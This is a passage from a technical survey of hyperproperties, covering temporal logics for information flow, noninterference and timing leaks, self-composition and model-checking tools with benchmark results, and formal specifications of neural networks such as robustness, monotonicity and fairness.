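where u is the input, x the controlled quantity and [0,10] a time interval in seconds. As defined in *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025), its basic statements can compare the values of several signals at once. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical System* (2019) uses a probabilistic relative of HyperSTL to analyse the sensitivity of powertrain controllers. The generality has a price. According to *On Verifying Timed Hyperproperties* (2018), a model checker for HyperSTL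 is very difficult to build, especially for systems modelled in proprietary tools such as Simulink, and the original work on the logic concentrated on testing.

A logic needs probabilities to express requirements about how likely an output is. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) discusses a program with two threads. The first counts a secret number h down to zero and then sets the public variable l to 2. The second sets l to 1. A scheduler picks the next thread by tossing a fair coin. The first thread takes 2h + 2 steps: h + 1 tests, h subtractions and one assignment. The final value of l is 1 only if all of these come before the second thread's single step, which has probability (1/2)^(2h+2). That is 1/4 for h = 0 and 1/4096 for h = 5. Both final values are possible for every h, so the program would satisfy a possibilistic requirement even though the probabilities depend on h.

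HyperPCTL quantifies over starting states σ and compares probabilities. For this program, the requirement is

∀σ. ∀σ′. (init_σ ∧ init_σ′) → P(F (end_σ ∧ (l = 1)_σ)) = P(F (end_σ′ ∧ (l = 1)_σ′)),

where "init" marks the starting states and "end" the end of the run. A similar formula rejects the bit service that outputs h in 99 runs out of 100, because the probability of y = 1 is 0.99 for one secret and 0.01 for the other.

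HyperPCTL cannot refer to conditional probabilities, and a system that keeps receiving inputs needs them. Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, give a formula for that case:

P(G (P(X o | [h, l, o]) = P(X o | [l, o]))) = 1.

The square brackets stand for the history so far. With probability 1, at every step, someone who knows the past secrets must be no better at predicting the next output than someone who knows only the past public inputs and outputs.

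In a distributed system, agents that must act at the same moment may need common knowledge of a fact, meaning that all of them know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end. HyperLTL can express that a single agent knows a fact in a run, which means that the fact holds in every run that looks the same to that agent. It cannot express common knowledge. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which agent 1 can observe only a and d, and agent 2 only c and d. Suppose the actual run is a, a, a, d, after which d repeats forever. Agent 2 cannot tell this run from a, a, b, d. If the run were a, a, b, d, agent 1 could not rule out a, a, c, d, and if it were a, a, c, d, agent 2 could not rule out a, b, c, d. The second state of that last run is b, so "the second state is a" is not common knowledge, even though both agents know it.

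Hyper²LTL can express common knowledge because it can quantify over sets of runs. A fact is common knowledge in a run π if there is a set X that contains π, contains every run that some agent cannot distinguish from a run in X, and contains only runs in which the fact holds.

Clarkson and Schneider's definition covers more hyperproperties than any of these logics can express. Finkbeiner writes that it arguably covers many concepts of privacy, explainability and fairness, but that no single specification language can yet express them all.

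### Formulas with nothing to compare

Checking a model against a correct formula can still prove nothing, because the two variables in ∀π. ∀π′ can refer to the same trace. A system with only one trace therefore satisfies every formula that requires all pairs of traces to agree. For example, if a modeller fixes h at 0 to keep a model of "copy" small, the model has the single trace (0, 0) and satisfies the noninterference formula.

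The condition on public inputs can cause the same problem. If each run has its own session number and the model treats that number as a public input, no two different runs start with the same public inputs. Observational determinism then holds whatever the program does with its secrets.

One safeguard is to check that the system has runs with different secrets to compare. For the bit service, ∃π. ∃π′. h_π ∧ ¬h_π′ confirms that both values of the secret occur. For a system with public inputs, the formula should also require that the two runs start with the same public values. Macedo and Pacheco build a safeguard into their reviewing model by requiring that some articles always be outside the observing reviewer's assignment, since otherwise there would be nothing to hide from that reviewer.

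### Comparing runs at the right moments

HyperLTL moves all traces forward in step, so checking a HyperLTL formula can indicate a leak when two runs do the same thing at different speeds. In *A Temporal Logic for Asynchronous Hyperproperties*, Baumeister, Coenen and colleagues (2021) take a small program that satisfies observational determinism and replace one assignment to the public variable with two machine-level steps, which compute the new value in a register and then store it in memory. The variable now changes one step later in one run than in the other, so the formula for observational determinism fails. This is a false alarm if the attacker can see the memory but cannot access the registers or measure time.

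Asynchronous HyperLTL removes the false alarm by letting traces pause. In the version of Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems*, β ▷ π means that β is the trace π with some states repeated, and observational determinism becomes

∀π₁. ∀π₂. ∃β₁ ▷ π₁. ∃β₂ ▷ π₂. (l_β₁ ↔ l_β₂) → G (o_β₁ ↔ o_β₂).

Two runs now agree if adding pauses can make their outputs match. Baumeister and colleagues used their logic to verify a range of compiler optimisations and a hardware bus protocol.

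Other logics handle time differently, including two that Bozzelli, Peron and Sánchez propose in *Asynchronous Extensions of HyperLTL*. Stuttering HyperLTL skips positions where nothing relevant changes, which suits an observer who cannot measure time. Context HyperLTL can hold some traces still while others advance, for requirements that mix synchronous and asynchronous comparisons. Model checking is undecidable for each of these logics in full, though Regaud and Zimmermann list decidable fragments of several.

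### What the observer can measure

An asynchronous formula is right only for an observer without a clock, because the pauses that remove false alarms also hide real timing differences. The choice between synchronous and asynchronous comparison therefore depends on what an attacker can measure.

Suppose a program checks a four-digit code from left to right and stops at the first wrong digit. For the guess 1999, it rejects the secret 1234 after two comparisons and the secret 5678 after one. Both runs return "wrong", so they look the same in a model whose only public output is the answer. But an attacker who can time the program can tell that the first digit was right in one run and wrong in the other. By finding the digits one at a time, the attacker needs at most 40 guesses, while someone without timing information could need 10,000.

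To catch this leak, the specification has to treat the time of the answer as public, for instance with a proposition "done" that must have the same truth value in two runs at every step. The formula must also compare the runs synchronously. The program can then satisfy the formula by always comparing all four digits, if each digit comparison takes the same time.

Clarkson and colleagues give an even shorter example, a loop that counts a secret number down to zero and does nothing else. It satisfies observational determinism because no public variable changes, but its running time reveals the secret.

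Running times vary from run to run, so requiring them to be equal would be too strict. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) instead requires that the probability of finishing within k steps be about the same for two different secrets. This protects against an attacker who checks after k steps whether the program has finished. A specifier worried about checks at other times has to add those times to the requirement. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) applied the requirement to GabFeed, a chat server, and confirmed an earlier finding that its timing leaks information.

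### Deciding what may be revealed

Even a password checker with constant timing violates observational determinism. For the same guess, it answers "right" for one secret and "wrong" for another, as it must. The owner therefore has to state which facts about the secret the program may reveal, which is called declassification. Clarkson and colleagues add the permitted fact to the condition of the formula:

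∀π. ∀π′. ((l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ X (pw_π ↔ pw_π′)) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′),

where l is the public input and pw means "the entered password is correct". Two runs may now differ if the password is correct in only one of them. If it is wrong in both, they must look the same. With "done" among the public outputs, this formula still rejects the digit-by-digit check, because two wrong guesses can take different times.

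A careless choice of the permitted fact can make the formula worthless. If the owner of the bit service declares that h itself may be revealed, the requirement becomes

∀π. ∀π′. (h_π ↔ h_π′) → G (y_π ↔ y_π′).

"Copy" and "negation" both satisfy it, and so does every deterministic service. A tool would report success without showing that the permission was too broad.

A requirement can limit how much information leaks instead of naming the fact that may leak. For deterministic programs whose secrets are all equally likely, Clarkson and colleagues limit the leak to n bits by forbidding any 2ⁿ + 1 runs that have the same public input and outputs that are all different from one another. With n = 1, the password checker passes because it has only two possible answers, but "copy" also passes, even though its single bit of output is the entire secret.

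Whether a bit is harmless depends on what it means to the people concerned, what an attacker already knows and how often the attacker can ask. Each wrong guess rules out only one code, but 10,000 guesses will find any four-digit code, and the formula for the password checker does not limit the number of attempts. The owner has to decide on that limit separately. Similarly, the organisers of the reviewing system have to decide whether a quota justifies letting a decision on one article reveal something about the reviews of others.

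## Verifying the requirement by comparing copies of the system

Most verification tools check each run of a program separately, so they cannot directly check noninterference, which compares two runs. Self-composition joins two copies of the program into one larger program. Each run of the larger program contains a run of each copy, so a requirement that compares two runs of the original program becomes a requirement on single runs of the larger one.

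### Self-composition

The simplest version runs the copies one after the other. The verifier makes a second copy P′ of a program P, renaming every variable x to x′ so that the copies share no memory. It then checks the program P; P′ for an ordinary property: if the public variables of the two copies are equal at the start, they are equal at the end, whatever the secrets were. Clarkson and Schneider credit this construction to Barthe and colleagues, and note that Terauchi and Aiken extended it to all 2-safety properties of deterministic programs.

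For the bit service, "copy" is the program y := h, and its self-composition is y := h; y′ := h′. If h is 0 and h′ is 1, the self-composition ends with y = 0 and y′ = 1. The outputs differ, so the check fails. The self-composition of "always 0" is y := 0; y′ := 0, which always ends with equal outputs, so the check passes.

If the first copy never stops, the second never starts, so this version suits only programs that finish. For a server, one runs the copies in parallel. The traces of the product system S × S are the sequences

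(t[0], t′[0]) (t[1], t′[1]) (t[2], t′[2]) …

for all traces t and t′ of S. The product of "copy" with itself has four traces, one for each ordered pair of runs:

| First copy (h, y) | Second copy (h′, y′) | Is y = y′? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | yes |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | no |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | yes |

The pair (0, 0) and (1, 1) breaks noninterference, and appears twice because the product contains it in both orders.

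For "always 0", the invariant "y = 0 and y′ = 0" proves noninterference because it holds in every starting state of the product, no later step changes y or y′, and it implies y = y′. The proof covers every possible pair of runs, while a monitor on a live system can compare only the runs that have happened.

### From k-safety to ordinary safety

The same method works with more copies. The k-fold product Sᵏ runs k copies of S in parallel. Clarkson and Schneider proved that for every k-safety requirement K there is an ordinary safety property P such that, for every system S,

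S meets K exactly when Sᵏ meets P.

P contains a combined trace if the k traces inside it, taken together as a small system, meet K. If S meets K, so do any k of its traces, because every hypersafety requirement is subset-closed. Every trace of Sᵏ is therefore in P. If S violates K, at most k partial runs are enough to show it. Combining full runs of S that extend these partial runs, with repeats if there are fewer than k, gives a trace of Sᵏ outside P. P is a safety property because the violation shows in finite parts of the k runs, and therefore in a finite part of the combined trace.

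Invariance arguments are relatively complete for safety properties, meaning that if the property holds, a proof exists, as long as one can state and prove the necessary facts about the program's data. The theorem extends this to k-safety, but not to hypersafety requirements that are not k-safety for any k, such as the one about secret shares with k left open.

### Keeping the copies in step

The number of combined states can grow very quickly with the number of copies. A system with 1,000 states has a million pairs of states and a billion triples. At 100 bytes per triple, storing all the triples takes 100 gigabytes.

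Often the product can reach only a small fraction of these combinations. Suppose a program only counts from 0 to 999. Two copies that step together reach 1,000 of the million pairs, because their counters are always equal, while copies that can step at any time can reach all million. The copies share no memory, so the order in which they step does not affect their results, and a verifier can choose a convenient one. A product program is a single program that interleaves the copies in such an order.

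A good order also makes proofs shorter. Suppose a program with a public input n adds up f(0), f(1), …, f(n − 1) for some complicated function f, and does something unrelated with a secret. If the copies run one after the other, the proof must specify the exact total the first copy computes, which requires reasoning about f. If they go through the loop together, the invariant "the counters are equal and the totals are equal" is enough, because both copies add the same f(i) at each step, whatever f is.

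This stops working if the secret determines how many times the loop runs. One copy then has to wait for the other, and someone has to find a rule for when it should wait. HyPA, one of the program verifiers that Macedo and Pacheco survey, aligns runs at the events an observer can see. Verifying a neural network on pairs of inputs also involves two copies, but the difficulty comes from the network's arithmetic.

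### Type systems and taint tracking

A type system for information flow works without copies. It labels each variable as public or secret and goes through the program text once. In a simple version, it rejects an assignment to a public variable if the assigned expression contains a secret or if the assignment is inside a branch that depends on a secret. Checking time grows with the length of the program instead of the number of states.

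Such a type system rejects some safe programs. The program "if h = 1 then y := 0 else y := 0" always outputs 0, and self-composition proves it safe, but the type system rejects it because the program assigns to y inside a branch on h. A programmer can usually rewrite the code to satisfy the type system, but sometimes this requires changing the design.

Taint tracking marks secret data while the program runs and copies the mark to everything computed from that data. It takes little computation and works on large programs, but it can miss leaks through branches. For example, the program "y := 0; if h = 1 then y := 1" skips the second assignment when h is 0, so y carries no mark, yet an observer who sees the output 0 can infer that h is 0. Taint tracking can also raise false alarms, for example on y := h − h. It is useful for finding mistakes, but unlike a type system with the rule about branches,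 it does not prove noninterference.

### Requirements that need a witness

None of these methods directly handles formulas with "there is a trace". Generalised noninterference requires that a suitable third run exist for every pair of runs. A product of three copies contains many triples whose third run is unsuitable, but these do not violate the requirement as long as a suitable third run exists for the same pair.

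One option is to state the existence claim in an ordinary logic, with a separate set of variables for each run. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Schneider and Lamport, 2021) does this in TLA, a temporal logic that already has industrial users and a model checker. Schneider and Lamport argue that verifying hyperproperties does not require new methods. Macedo and Pacheco point out, however, that the user has to help produce the witness.

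Schneider and Lamport also show that a witness can fail to exist even when nothing leaks. Suppose a system alternates between changing its public value and changing its secret value. One run changes the public value, then the secret value, then the public value again. A second run changes the public value, pauses for a step, then changes the secret value. A witness with the first run's public values and the second run's secret values would have to change both at the third step, which the system never does, so the check fails. Schneider and Lamport fix this by letting the witness match versions of the two runs with pauses added.

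### Model checking with automata

For finite-state systems, an algorithm can decide whether the witnesses exist. It uses Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite sequences. An automaton accepts a sequence if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. For generalised noninterference, ∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. ψ, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Translate ψ into an automaton that reads three traces side by side and accepts the triples that satisfy ψ.
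2. Combine it with the system so that the third trace must be a real trace of the system, then remove that trace from the input. The resulting automaton B accepts a pair of traces exactly when a witness exists for it.
3. Check that B accepts every pair of traces of the system.

For "copy", B accepts a pair of traces if some trace of the service has the first trace's secret and the second trace's output. B rejects the pair (0, 0) and (1, 1) because "copy" does not have the required trace (0, 1), so the requirement fails.

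The last step takes the most computation. The basic method builds the complement of B, an automaton that accepts exactly what B rejects, and looks for a pair of system traces that it accepts. The complement can be exponentially larger than B. If the formula has more alternations, the algorithm has to take a complement at each one, and the growth compounds. Finkbeiner describes a more efficient way to handle the last complement, using a language inclusion checker to test whether B accepts all the system's traces without necessarily building the whole complement.

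Finkbeiner also lists the exact complexity classes for a fixed formula as the system model grows:

| Quantifier alternations | Tree-shaped model | Model without cycles | Any finite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | L | NL | NL |
| 1 | L | NP or coNP | PSPACE |
| k | L | level k of the polynomial hierarchy | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE |

L and NL need memory that grows only with the logarithm of the model's size, though an NL algorithm may also guess. PSPACE allows polynomial memory. A formula with two alternations can need exponential memory (EXPSPACE), and one with three can need doubly exponential memory (2-EXPSPACE). Observational determinism is in NL and generalised noninterference is in PSPACE. Tree-shaped models look cheap partly because a tree lists every run separately, so the tree may itself be enormous. (In the first two kinds of model, a run that ends repeats its last state, which does not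 count as a cycle.)

### Choosing the witness step by step

Another approach treats the formula as a game. One player builds the "for all" runs one state at a time, and the other answers each move with the next state of the witness. If the second player has a strategy that always wins, the requirement holds. A person can supply the strategy, or a program can search for it.

The second player can lose even when the requirement is true. Suppose a system can produce every infinite sequence of bits, and the requirement is that for every run there is another whose first bit equals the second bit of the original. Such a run always exists, but the second player must choose its first bit after seeing only the first bit of the original. The opponent can then pick the other value for the original's second bit.

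A prophecy variable solves this by recording a prediction about the rest of the run, here the value of the second bit. The player may read the prediction and wins automatically if it is wrong. Finkbeiner reports that adding prophecy variables makes the method complete. In practice, strategies have been less efficient than the theory suggests. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) found in *AutoHyper* that strategies performed worse than automata.

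### Looking only so far ahead

Bounded model checking limits the search to runs of some length d. For a trace property, this produces a SAT problem, in which a solver determines whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a formula. *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour, 2020) introduced the first such method for HyperLTL. The method produces a quantified Boolean formula (QBF), which can also contain "for all" and "there is", so the quantifiers over traces translate directly into quantifiers in the formula.

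The result of the check depends on what we assume about the steps after d. Suppose the formula contains G p and p has held at every step so far. An optimistic check treats G p as true, while a pessimistic check treats it as false because p might fail later. A violation found by the optimistic check is therefore genuine, as is a success found by the pessimistic check. An optimistic success or a pessimistic violation is inconclusive. If every run halts within d steps, both violations and successes can be conclusive.

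Loops can extend the conclusions to infinite runs, but several traces may start looping at different times and with different periods. If one repeats every two steps and another every three, the pair repeats only every six. *Efficient Loop Conditions for Bounded Model Checking Hyperproperties* (Hsu, Sánchez and colleagues, 2023) gives methods that use short loops and still guarantee the answer to the original question. A newer tool, HyperLasso, searches for counterexamples with a finite beginning followed by an endlessly repeated cycle, and confirms them with an LTL model checker.

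### What no algorithm can decide

HyperLTL model checking is decidable for finite-state systems, though it can take a long time. Satisfiability is the separate problem of whether any set of traces could meet a formula. It matters because every system fails an unsatisfiable formula, so failing one reveals nothing about the system.

Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for formulas without quantifier alternation and EXPSPACE-complete when "there is" comes before "for all". When "for all" comes before "there is", it is Σ¹₁-complete, much harder than the halting problem. The difficulty drops to coRE if the part after the quantifiers is a safety property, so a procedure can eventually detect every unsatisfiable formula but may run forever on a satisfiable one.

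Beutner and colleagues use a small example to show why the problem is hard. Each trace describes an agent that receives a message exactly once and sends it on at the next step. The hyperproperty requires that whenever an agent sends, some agent receives at that moment. An agent that receives at step 5 sends at step 6, so another must receive at step 6, another at step 7, and so on. Only an infinite set of traces satisfies these requirements, so a search through finite sets will never find one. It is still decidable whether this kind of formula can be satisfied, even together with an arbitrary LTL specification of the individual runs.

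Synthesis, which asks for an implementation that meets a formula, is undecidable even for formulas with only "for all" quantifiers.

No algorithm can decide even whether an arbitrary program with unbounded data halts, so verification tools for such programs are limited in automation or generality. Of the tools Macedo and Pacheco survey, Hypra handles general hyperproperties but often needs invariants from the user. HyHorn covers a narrower class by turning the problem into logical constraints for existing solvers. Another tool uses symbolic execution to search only for violations.

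### Current tools

MCHyper, the oldest of the main HyperLTL model checkers, works on hardware circuits. For formulas without quantifier alternation, it joins copies of the circuit with a monitor circuit that detects violations, and passes the result to an ordinary hardware model checker. For other formulas, it needs a strategy for choosing the witness. AutoHyper, which uses automata, was the first complete model checker to handle any sequence of quantifiers without hints from the user. *HyperQB* (Hsu, Bonakdarpour and Sánchez, 2021) presents a bounded checker that the user can set to look for violations or to find witnesses. Macedo and Pacheco's extension of Alloy, a high-level modelling language, uses a checker called HyperSMV, which has an automata-based mode and a bounded mode.

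Pacheco (2026), in *OmegaHyper*, rebuilt AutoHyper to work with smaller automata, partly by splitting the formula. He compared the result with four other tools on 120 published problems, using a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. The table gives times in seconds for six of the problems. A dash means the tool gave no verdict because it ran out of time or memory, didn't support the model format, or returned an inconclusive result. The number of states is the total for all the copies together, rounded to the nearest power of ten.

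| Problem | Correct answer | States | AutoHyper | HyperSMV (automata) | OmegaHyper | HyperQB | HyperSMV (bounded) | HyperLasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust robot route, 60 × 60 grid | holds | 10⁷ | 318 | 12 | 1.1 | 366 | 16 | 201 |
| PIN comparison, 4 bits | violated | 10⁹ | – | – | 3.1 | – | – | 2.2 |
| Reviewing, leaky rule, 3 reviewers, 2 articles | violated | 10¹² | – | 128 | – | – | 0.7 | 1.5 |
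| Reviewing, safe rule, 3 reviewers, 2 articles | holds | 10¹¹ | – | – | 797 | – | – | – |
| Reviewing, leaky rule, 3 reviewers, 3 articles | violated | 10²⁸ | – | – | – | – | – | 1.7 |
| Reviewing, safe rule, 3 reviewers, 3 articles | holds | 10²⁶ | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The reviewing problems concern generalised noninterference in the conference system. The leaky rule lets the editor draw on reviews of other articles, and the safe rule does not. HyperLasso finds a violation under the leaky rule in only 1.7 seconds, among about 10²⁸ states, because the time a bounded search takes depends mainly on the counterexample's length. Proving that the safe rule never leaks requires covering the entire state space, and no tool managed this with three articles.

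The same pattern holds across the benchmarks. OmegaHyper decided 37 problems that no bounded tool did, and 34 of these required a proof that no counterexample or witness exists. Bounded tools decided four problems that OmegaHyper did not, all with short witnesses in very large models. Three problems were not decided by any tool. Almost all the formulas had a single alternation, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the tools perform on formulas with more alternations.

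Much of the improvement comes from storing fewer states. In a three-bit version of the PIN problem, OmegaHyper does not create a separate state for each value of the PIN, which never changes, or for each choice of which thread runs next. This reduces the model from 9,342 states to 731.

### Reading the result

When a formula has only "for all" quantifiers, a developer can check a counterexample by replaying its runs on the real system. The violation is real if the runs behave as the tool reported, and otherwise the model is wrong.

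The evidence of a violation is less direct when the requirement has "there is" after "for all". The PIN program compares a secret with a changing internal value, and the requirement is that some other PIN could have led to the same public result. OmegaHyper returns a run with the PIN 001 in which the two values become equal and the comparison affects the result. A developer can replay that run, but has to rely on the tool to establish that no run with a different PIN gives the same public result.

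A successful check applies only to the model and size that the user chose. A proof for three reviewers and two articles does not cover a conference with 300 reviewers. A check that runs out of time or memory does not show whether the system meets the requirement. For example, OmegaHyper gave no verdict on either of the two largest reviewing problems, although one system leaks and the other does not. In such cases, the user can try a smaller model, or a bounded tool if a violation seems likely.

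An inconclusive result from a bounded tool may still rule out violations up to the chosen depth. Macedo and Pacheco checked SNARK, a queue that several processes can use at the same time and whose original design had a subtle bug. The requirement was that every concurrent run have a matching run in which the operations happen one after another in a compatible order. Their bounded check found the bug in 19 seconds. On the corrected design, the check took five and a half hours and was inconclusive because it covered only eight steps. OmegaHyper later took 11 seconds to prove that the corrected model meets the requirement.

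## Specifying neural networks: the classification by Seshia and colleagues

A verification tool needs a formal requirement to check, and for many neural networks nobody knows how to write one. For example, a complete specification for a network that detects cars in camera images would have to separate every image that shows a car from every image that does not. Developers train a network because they cannot state such a rule. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) proposed specifying the whole system that contains the network instead. For testing the network itself, they thought a "likely specification" inferred from examples could be enough.

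Two years later, Seshia and colleagues combined this approach with a survey of the requirements that researchers do place on networks.

### The braking system and its detector

Their main example is automatic emergency braking. A camera takes an image, a network detects and classifies the objects in it, and a controller decides whether to brake. The car's movement then affects the next image. The system must keep a minimum safe distance Δ from obstacles while the car is moving:

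G (moving → dist(car, obstacle) > Δ).

This formula doesn't refer to images or labels, so nobody has to define what a car looks like. It is an ordinary safety property because a single run in which the moving car comes too close violates it.

Without the condition "moving", a parked car would violate the requirement whenever a pedestrian walked past. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021), a later talk on the subject, leaves the condition out of the formula. Whether the requirement can be satisfied also depends on the model of the environment. If the model lets an obstacle appear one metre in front of a fast car, no braking system can meet the formula.

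A system-level requirement also shows which of the detector's errors matter. Seshia's talk includes two road images that the image classifier Inception-v3 misclassified. Only one of the errors was a hazard for the braking system.

However, the formula does not determine what the detector should output for a given image. Seshia and colleagues could use it to find regions of the input space where dangerous errors were likely, but they describe these regions as guidance for a search, not as a specification of the network. Verifying the network on its own takes component-level requirements, which refer to the network's inputs and outputs.

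### Requirements on the network itself

A network computes a function f, so the trace of one run is the pair (x, f(x)), and the network as a system is the set of all such pairs. For a network without randomness or memory, "for all traces" therefore means "for all inputs". The survey's first grouping is by meaning and has the following classes, some of which overlap.

**Robustness.** Local robustness concerns small changes to one chosen input x, such as a particular photograph. An attack with the perturbation δ succeeds if

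μ(δ) < β ∧ δ ∈ A ∧ f(x + δ) ∈ T(x).

Here μ measures the size of the perturbation, β is the limit on that size, A contains the allowed perturbations, and T(x) contains the outputs the attacker wants, such as every label except the correct one. The network is robust at x if no δ satisfies the formula. Researchers often look for the smallest successful perturbation instead. If its size is 0.03, the network is robust at x for every limit β up to 0.03.

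Global robustness covers all inputs. One version requires that no attack succeed at any x. Another compares the network's outputs with each other:

∀x₁. ∀x₂. (μ(x₁ − x₂) < β ∧ x₁ − x₂ ∈ A) → f(x₁) ≈ f(x₂).

The relation ≈, which means that two outputs are similar, must be defined carefully. If it means "the same label" and small steps connect any two inputs, then all inputs must get the same label, so only a constant network meets the requirement. For example, a network that approves loans from an income of 50,000 upwards fails because it treats 49,999 and 50,000 differently.

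Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, describe several ways to avoid this. One can limit the change in the network's numerical scores, or add an output that marks inputs where the network is not robust. One can also require Lipschitz continuity, ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K‖x₁ − x₂‖, which limits how fast the output can change. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require the two inputs to get the same label only when the network is highly confident in its label for at least one of them.

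Average-case robustness limits the quantity

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ ∈ A of ℓ(x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label, ℓ measures how wrong the output is, and D is the distribution of examples. For each example, one finds the worst allowed perturbation, and then averages the results over D.

**Input-output relations** have the form ∀x. P(x) → Q(x, f(x)), as in ordinary program verification. A complete specification is easy to write for a network that sorts lists. P(x) could be "x is a list of numbers", and Q(x, f(x)) could be "the output contains the same numbers in increasing order".

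**Semantic invariance.** The specifier divides the inputs into groups X₁, X₂ and so on, and requires f(x) = f(x′) for any two inputs in the same group. For example, moving or rescaling a car within an image should not change whether the network reports a car. The groups need limits, since a car that shrinks far enough becomes a single pixel.

**Monotonicity.** If one input ranks at least as high as another, so must its output:

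∀x₁. ∀x₂. x₁ ⪯ x₂ → f(x₁) ⪯ f(x₂).

If a bank's neural network approves a loan for one applicant, it should also approve the same loan for an applicant with a higher income, all else being equal. A network that approves an applicant earning 30,000 and refuses an otherwise identical one earning 40,000 breaks this rule, though either decision could be right by itself.

The condition "all else being equal" is easy to omit from the formula. Boetius and Leue compare every pair of inputs in which one chosen attribute is at least as high in one input as in the other, without requiring the remaining attributes to match. If the chosen attribute is income, two applicants with the same income would have to receive the same score even if only one of them was deep in debt. A correct formula also requires all the other attributes to be equal.

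**Fairness.** Seshia and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Individual fairness requires similar outputs for similar people. Its form is the same as that of global robustness, but the definition of similarity is different. Athavale and colleagues divide each input into a sensitive attribute a and the remaining attributes r, and require

∀(a, r). ∀(a′, r′). (‖r − r′‖ ≤ ε ∧ a ≠ a′) → class(f(a, r)) = class(f(a′, r′)).

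Group fairness compares rates. One example is demographic parity, which requires the chance of approval to be the same in each group:

P(f(x) = approve | a = 0) = P(f(x) = approve | a = 1).

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) connects demographic parity with the "80% rule", a legal guideline that a minority's selection rate in hiring should be at least 80% of the majority's.

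Counterfactual fairness requires that a person receive the same decision in the actual world and in a world where that person's protected attribute is different. It needs a causal model, because changing the attribute may change other data too. For example, if a woman had been a man, her employment history might also have been different.

Many guarantees in machine learning hold only if the inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Seshia and colleagues suggest stating such assumptions as probabilistic programs, which generate inputs at random. One of their examples is Scenic, a language for describing road scenes. Coverage criteria are used to assess a set of tests, for instance by how many of the network's neurons the tests activate. Their survey also includes temporal requirements on networks with memory, and requirements on the algorithms that train networks.

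### Which requirements can one run break?

The table gives the survey's second classification, with a reason added for each entry.

| Requirement | Class in the survey | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance in the braking system | Trace property | One run with the moving car too close breaks it |
| Input-output relation | Trace property | One input that satisfies P, with an output that violates Q, breaks it |
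| Local robustness | Trace property | One perturbed input with a forbidden output breaks it |
| Temporal requirement on a network with memory | Trace property | One sequence of inputs and outputs breaks it |
| Requirement on a learning algorithm | Usually a trace property | One incorrect run of the algorithm breaks it |
| A test activates a certain neuron | Trace property | The record of that test settles it |
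| Global robustness | 2-safety | Two close inputs with dissimilar outputs break it |
| Semantic invariance | 2-safety | Two inputs from one group with different outputs break it |
| Monotonicity | 2-safety | Two inputs whose outputs are in the wrong order break it |
| Fairness | Probabilistic hyperproperty | Approval rates depend on decisions across the population |
| Average-case robustness | Probabilistic hyperproperty | The average depends on all inputs and how common they are |
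| Distributional assumption | Property of many traces together | One input is compatible with many distributions |
| Total coverage of a test suite | Hyperproperty | The total depends on all the tests |

Some system-level requirements are hyperproperties too, including security policies such as noninterference. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) gives the example of requiring a robot to take the shortest possible path. To judge one route, an observer has to know what other routes the robot could have taken.

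### Where the right answer comes from

The table classifies local robustness as a trace property and global robustness as a hyperproperty. But the number of runs needed to show a violation depends more on what determines the correct output than on how many inputs the requirement covers.

Suppose the specification gives the correct label for the photograph x, and the set T(x) contains all the other labels. Then a single run that assigns a nearby image x′ a label in T(x) proves a violation. The same holds if the specification gives labels for all inputs. The version of global robustness that rules out successful attacks at every x is therefore a trace property when the specification fixes T.

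Suppose the requirement is only that x and x′ get the same label, whatever it is. A network that labels both images "car" is robust, and so is one that labels both "no car". A network that labels x "car" and x′ "no car" isn't robust, but each of its two runs also occurs in one of the robust networks. The proof about the bit service applies, with the image in place of the secret bit and the label in place of the output. The requirement is 2-safety even though it concerns a single chosen photograph.

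Athavale and colleagues define local robustness by this comparison of labels, but call it a safety property because a verifier usually runs the network on x once, records the label and treats it as the right answer. One more run can then reveal a violation. The recorded label applies only to that network, so if retraining changes the label of x, the verifier has to record the new one.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, include both targeted and untargeted attacks in one definition. A targeted attack tries to produce a particular wrong label y, so it succeeds if f(x′) = y. An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ f(x), which compares two outputs of the network. Later works, including *CertiFair* (2022) and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), still tend to divide the cases into local and global.

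Requirements on pairs are useful for perception because they need no correct labels. Nobody can define which images show a car, but an engineer can still require that slightly brighter light not change the network's answer. However, a network that labels every image "no car" also meets global robustness and semantic invariance. Like the service that always outputs 0, it is consistent but useless, because a car that relied on it would not brake.

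### Averages over a population

After listing robustness, semantic invariance and monotonicity, Seshia and colleagues write that "all of the hyperproperties in this context" are 2-safety. This is wrong if it covers every hyperproperty in the survey, but they discuss fairness and average-case robustness only afterwards, so they may not have meant to include them.

Group fairness is the clearest exception. Suppose a bank has 20 equally likely applicants, ten from a majority and ten from a minority, and its network always makes the same decision for the same applicant. It approves seven majority applicants and four minority applicants. The ratio of the minority's approval rate to the majority's is 4/7, or about 0.57, which breaks the 80% rule. An auditor who knows the population but not the network needs at least 12 decisions to prove the violation, such as seven majority approvals and five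 minority refusals. With fewer, the remaining decisions could still bring the ratio up to 0.8.

The number of decisions needed to determine the approval rates grows with the population. If applicants can differ continuously, for instance in income, any particular applicant may have probability zero. No finite number of decisions then determines the rates, so demographic parity is not k-safety for any k.

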